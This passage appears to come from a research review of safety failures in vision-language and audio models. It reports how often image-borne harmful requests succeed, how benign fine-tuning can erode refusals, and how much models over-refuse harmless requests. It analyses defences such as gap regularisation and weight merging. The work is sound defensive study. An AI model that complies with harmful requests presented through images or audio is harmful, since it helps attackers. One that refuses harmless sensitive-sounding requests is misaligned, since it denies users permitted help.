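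‖μ_v − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_v + Σ_t − 2(Σ_v Σ_t)^½),

where μ_v and μ_t are the averages of the image and text clouds, and Σ_v and Σ_t are covariance matrices that describe their spread. MIR is the logarithm of the sum of these distances over all layers.

The researchers compared MIR with the rate of unsafe answers to 750 harmful typed prompts from HADES, each paired with a related web image. Across five models, this rate had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR measured after visual tuning and 0.78 with MIR measured before it. The two MIR values correlated at 0.93, so models that started with a wide gap tended to keep one. But with five independent models, a correlation as strong as 0.71 would arise by chance almost one time in five, and these models are not independent because some share the same pretrained connector.

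The gap is already there before visual tuning, but tuning can narrow or widen it. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA shared a connector, and both had an MIR of 3.35 after connector training. Full visual tuning lowered it to 3.09, while tuning with LoRA, the small add-on matrices, raised it to 3.81. The difference was much smaller for the 13-billion-parameter versions, which went from 2.69 to 2.71 and 2.80.

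Ordinary connector training does not penalise image vectors for lying far from word vectors. Gap-regularised pretraining, or REGAP, adds such a penalty. (It is unrelated to adaptive drift correction, which has nearly the same name.) If v₁ to v_m are the image vectors and t₁ to t_n are the word vectors of the caption, the penalty is

L_sim = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖².

The program scales this term to about the size of the caption loss and adds the two. As usual at this stage, training updates only the connector.

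The paper describes the penalty as fine-grained matching between image and text, but the algebra suggests otherwise. Since the word vectors are fixed, the penalty equals

(1/m) Σₐ ‖vₐ − t̄‖² + a constant,

where t̄ is the caption's average word vector. It therefore pulls every part of the picture toward the same point, not toward the word that names it. This makes images more like text, but it could also make them fainter as signals, and a model that partly ignores a picture would also answer a harmful typed request more safely. The model could clearly still see, because its average on ten ordinary visual tests fell only from 49.6 to 48.5.

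On the HADES prompts with web images, REGAP lowered the unsafe rate from 68.3% to 52.0%. Applying the penalty during visual tuning instead lowered it only to 67.0%, and sometimes made the model produce useless output. The timing might matter because a model that already represents images much like text has less chance to learn a separate rule for images. But the compliance such a model learns from image examples might then spread to text. The paper's text-only results come from the original Vicuna backbone, not from the tuned models, so they cannot show whether this happened.

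### Whether the gains from gap remedies add up

The same researchers combined REGAP with CMRM and with two replacement image encoders, SimCLIP and RobustCLIP, trained so that small malicious changes to an image have little effect on the output. The table gives unsafe rates for a LoRA-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over seven tests.

| Defence | Average unsafe rate (%) | Reduction in points | Sum of the separate reductions |
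|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | – | – |
| REGAP | 44.8 | 5.6 | – |
| CMRM | 45.2 | 5.2 | – |
| SimCLIP | 44.2 | 6.2 | – |
| RobustCLIP | 43.9 | 6.5 | – |
| REGAP and CMRM | 40.5 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| REGAP and SimCLIP | 33.5 | 16.9 | 11.8 |
| REGAP and RobustCLIP | 33.6 | 16.8 | 12.1 |

REGAP by itself helped mainly where the harmful request was typed. It lowered rates by an average of 10.8 points on the three HADES tests, but by 1.6 points on the four tests from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, which put the harmful content in the picture. The pattern was less clear in ShareGPT4V, where REGAP also lowered the FigStep rate from 46.9% to 35.1%.

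On average, the combined gain from REGAP and CMRM is almost the sum of their separate gains. This is surprising for two methods that target the same gap, because if REGAP had closed it, CMRM would have had nothing left to correct. The average includes some tests where the gains overlap and others where the combined gain exceeds the sum, and these differences nearly cancel. On the HADES prompts with web images, the methods separately reduced the unsafe rate by 16.3 and 15.2 points, but together by only 22.2. On images with adversarial changes, the separate reductions were 11.1 and 18.1 points and the combined reduction was 21.1. On MM-SafetyBench pictures of printed words, however, CMRM alone raised the unsafe rate by 2.4 points and REGAP alone lowered it by 4.5, yet together they lowered it by 8.9.

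With the replacement encoders, the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by about 5 points. It also exceeds a proportional estimate. If each defence removed the same proportion of unsafe answers as it does alone, REGAP and SimCLIP together would bring the rate to about 39%, but the actual rate is 33.5%. Perhaps a steadier encoder gives the connector more consistent vectors to align, but the experiments do not test that explanation.

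The paper's averages do not support its description of the combined results as on a par with text-only models. The original Vicuna's average rate of unsafe answers on text was 12.4%, so the best combination removed less than half of the 38-point difference. On FigStep, the model with that combination still gave unsafe answers to 44.0% of requests, compared with 0.5% for Vicuna on text.

All four defences act on the image side, by changing the encoder, the connector or the hidden states, and none restores forgotten refusals. The combinations show how different repairs to image inputs interact, but not how forgetting interacts with unfamiliar inputs. Some of the remaining unsafe answers could come from forgetting, some from the remaining gap, and some because the model never learned to recognise certain harms in pictures.

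### Compliance that only images trigger

Suppose visual tuning changes the weights so that the model has a strong tendency to answer whenever a hidden state looks like it came from an image. Tests on text would find no forgetting, and representation alignment would succeed because it removes the image-like features that trigger this tendency. The unfamiliar-input account predicts both results, even though tuning created the fault. Without a model from before tuning, researchers could not tell this case from one in which the ability to refuse is intact but images fail to trigger it.

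Experiments on audio models provide evidence that harmless training can have this effect. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on harmless spoken questions. They kept the audio encoders frozen, so a given recording produced the same encoder output before and after training. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at most 8% of AdvBench requests converted to speech. Training on the quarter of a harmless dataset closest in meaning to harmful requests raised Kimi-Audio's attack success rate from 4.6% to 87.1%. Training on a random quarter raised it only to 5.4%.

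The encoder's output had not changed, so the loss must have come from changes to the rest of the model. The contrast between the two quarters suggests that the model learned to comply most readily with inputs resembling its new training data. But this pattern did not hold with three-quarters of the data, when the examples closest in meaning raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 16.9% and a random selection raised it to 32.7%. These rates cover only spoken requests, so they don't show that the new compliance was confined to sound. The three models had also already been trained on audio, so the results don't show how their original backbones would have responded to speech.

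A model can also learn to be more cautious with images. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests when they were sent as plain text. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached blank images of three sizes, it refused 73%, 76% and 86%. When they instead added filler text that took up about as much of the input as each image, it refused only 47% to 54%, so the model was responding to the image, not the longer input. Earlier Qwen models showed no significant change with a blank image, so this response probably comes from how Qwen3-VL was trained, not from unfamiliarity alone.

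The way images shift a model's internal state also varies. Zou and colleagues found that adding pictures to harmful requests moved LLaVA's internal state toward the one it has for safe requests. In Gemma 3 4B, D'Incà and colleagues found that both safe and unsafe pictures shifted the state toward refusal. Subtracting the average state for coloured images made safe and unsafe pictures easier to separate in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. If images can move one model toward answering and another toward refusing, the effect of the gap must depend partly on training or architecture, not just on the addition of vision.

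### What weight merging can separate

If visual tuning added image skills and reduced safety through separate weight changes, developers could in principle undo the changes that reduced safety and keep the others. Lee and colleagues' weight-merging experiment seems at first to show this separation. They averaged the weights of two models, giving 40% to one trained on VLGuard after visual tuning and 60% to one with extra training on conversations about images.

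The table shows Vicuna's results as percentages. The last row gives what the scores would be if they mixed in the same proportions as the weights.

| Model | Text attacks that succeeded | Image attacks that succeeded | Safe questions refused | Visual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned | 1.0 | 1.1 | 92.8 | 39.9 |
| Chat-tuned | 57.6 | 93.1 | 24.7 | 61.9 |
| Merged | 0.8 | 1.1 | 31.1 | 49.4 |
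| 40/60 mix of the scores | 35.0 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 53.1 |

The merged model kept all of the safety-tuned model's resistance to attacks and lost most of its over-refusal. With Llama 2 Chat, merging also brought visual ability back up from about 42% in the safety-tuned model to 61.6%. Much of that gain may come from fewer unnecessary refusals, since the safety-tuned model had failed almost completely on only one of the three visual tests.

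Both merged models descended from the same visually tuned model. Let V be that model's weights, s the change from safety tuning and c the change from chat tuning. The merged weights are

0.4(V + s) + 0.6(V + c) = V + 0.4s + 0.6c.

The merged model keeps all of V, including every change that visual tuning made to the backbone. Merging added 40% of a safety update, which was evidently enough, and did not reverse any forgetting. This shows that a model can become safe again without undoing its visual tuning, and that the safety and chat updates can coexist. A useful control would be V + 0.4s, without the chat update, because the smaller safety update alone might have worked equally well. Lee and colleagues also chose the 40% share for its safety and visual scores, which makes the merged model's results look somewhat better than they might on a fresh test.

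To test whether forgetting is separable, researchers would need to merge the finished model with its original backbone. If θ₀ is the backbone's weights, the mixture is

θ₀ + λ(V − θ₀),

and lowering λ from 1 to 0 gradually removes the effect of visual tuning. If text refusals returned well before image refusals, forgetting could not be the only cause of the image problem. If both returned only as the model lost its ability to use images, the harmful and useful parts of the change would be hard to separate.

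Researchers have tried similar merges in other settings. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that merging fine-tuned text models with their original versions reduces the safety loss and preserves what they learned. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) describes merging a vision-language model with its own backbone to make it reply in the user's language. A mixture with 75% of the backbone's weights did this almost perfectly but performed worse on images. Merging to restore safety might also weaken performance on images.

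### A two-by-two test of the interaction

A direct test needs the same harmful requests in text and image form, given to the model with its original backbone and with its tuned one. The four attack success rates are:

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | A | D |
| Tuned backbone | B | C |

The image penalty is D − A before tuning and C − B after it. The interaction is the difference between them,

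I = (C − B) − (D − A).

Suppose the original backbone answers 10% of harmful requests as text and 30% as images, while the tuned one answers 50% and 95%. The image penalty grows from 20 to 45 points, so the interaction is +25 points. Tuning has damaged image safety by 25 points more than text safety, as we would expect if it taught the model to comply with images in particular. An interaction of zero would mean that the two effects add up. A negative interaction would mean that they overlap, for instance because the original backbone already answers most harmful requests given as images, so tuning has little safety left to remove.

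Lee and colleagues' figures supply three of the four cells, if we again treat their tests as comparable. With A = 10.4, B = 54.4 and C = 96.2, the interaction is 52.2 − D, so its sign depends on D, the missing value.

The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale, because rates cannot rise above 100%. If D were 60%, the interaction would be −7.8 percentage points. But it would be positive if measured in odds (successful attacks per failed attack), because an image would multiply the odds by about 13 before tuning and 21 after it. For these figures, the two scales give opposite signs whenever D is between 52% and 71%. Researchers should therefore choose a scale before they see the results, and avoid requests that nearly every model answers.

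The cell for the original backbone with images is also difficult to measure fairly. The backbone needs a connector, and if the two models have different connectors, they differ in more than the backbone. One solution is to train the connector with the backbone frozen, then tune a copy of the backbone with the connector fixed. The connector would need training on questions as well as captions, or the original model might give harmless replies only because it did not understand the request. That training could make the connector encourage answers, so the data should include refusals or at least be the same for both models.

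### The closest existing evidence

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to fill all four cells, but several compare text and images in finished models. Li and colleagues tested ten models by adding a harmful picture to a harmful typed request. Refusals fell by 13.8 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11.4 in GLM-4.1V. In the other eight models, refusals either fell by at most 3.5 points or rose, with the largest rise, 10.0 points, in Qwen3-VL-2B. So when the harmful request is typed, adding a picture reduces refusals only slightly, if at all, in many newer models. But Li and colleagues had selected requests that models usually refused as text, so their test was poorly suited to detecting forgetting.

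*SafeMT* (2025) replaced the images in MM-SafetyBench with detailed descriptions. Every model became safer except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, whose backbone Meta probably kept frozen. That exception would fit the idea that tuning makes models less safe with images, although the smaller Llama 3.2 Vision model became much less safe with images in another test. *Text2VLM* (2025) reports lower refusal rates with images for LLaVA and VILA models, especially on medical requests. On its other datasets, the models already refused few text requests, so images could not lower the refusal rate much further.

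The survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) cites two relevant audio studies. In one, models accepted spoken requests like those they refused in text. In the other, models were much less safe than their backbone language models. Both comparisons matter for judging whether the two causes act together, but they come from separate experiments.

Researchers also don't seem to have compared data mixing alone, representation alignment alone, and both together in the same model. Guo and colleagues compared VLGuard tuning with drift correction but did not combine them. MMAligner trains the weights to move the representations, so its success doesn't show how much each change contributed.

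Li and colleagues' work on safety neurons comes closest to a two-by-two experiment. They suppressed the neurons that help a model refuse harmful text, which imitates forgetting, and measured how refusal rates changed for typed and pictured versions of the same harmful intentions. On average, refusal rates fell by 43 percentage points for typed requests and 20 for pictured ones. GLM-4.1V's rate fell by 65.0 points for typed requests and did not fall for pictured ones, but it had refused only 10.4% of the pictured requests to begin with. A negative interaction could arise this way, because once one cause has removed most refusals, the other has few left to remove.

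Qwen3.5-9B showed the opposite pattern. It lost 8.0 points on typed requests and 32.7 on pictured ones, although it had originally refused over 90% of both. Perhaps it refused typed requests by a wide margin and pictured ones only narrowly, so the same damage made it answer more of the pictured requests. The direction of the interaction may therefore differ between models. But the experiment can't show what visual tuning does, because Li and colleagues found the neurons using text and suppressed them in models that could already process images.
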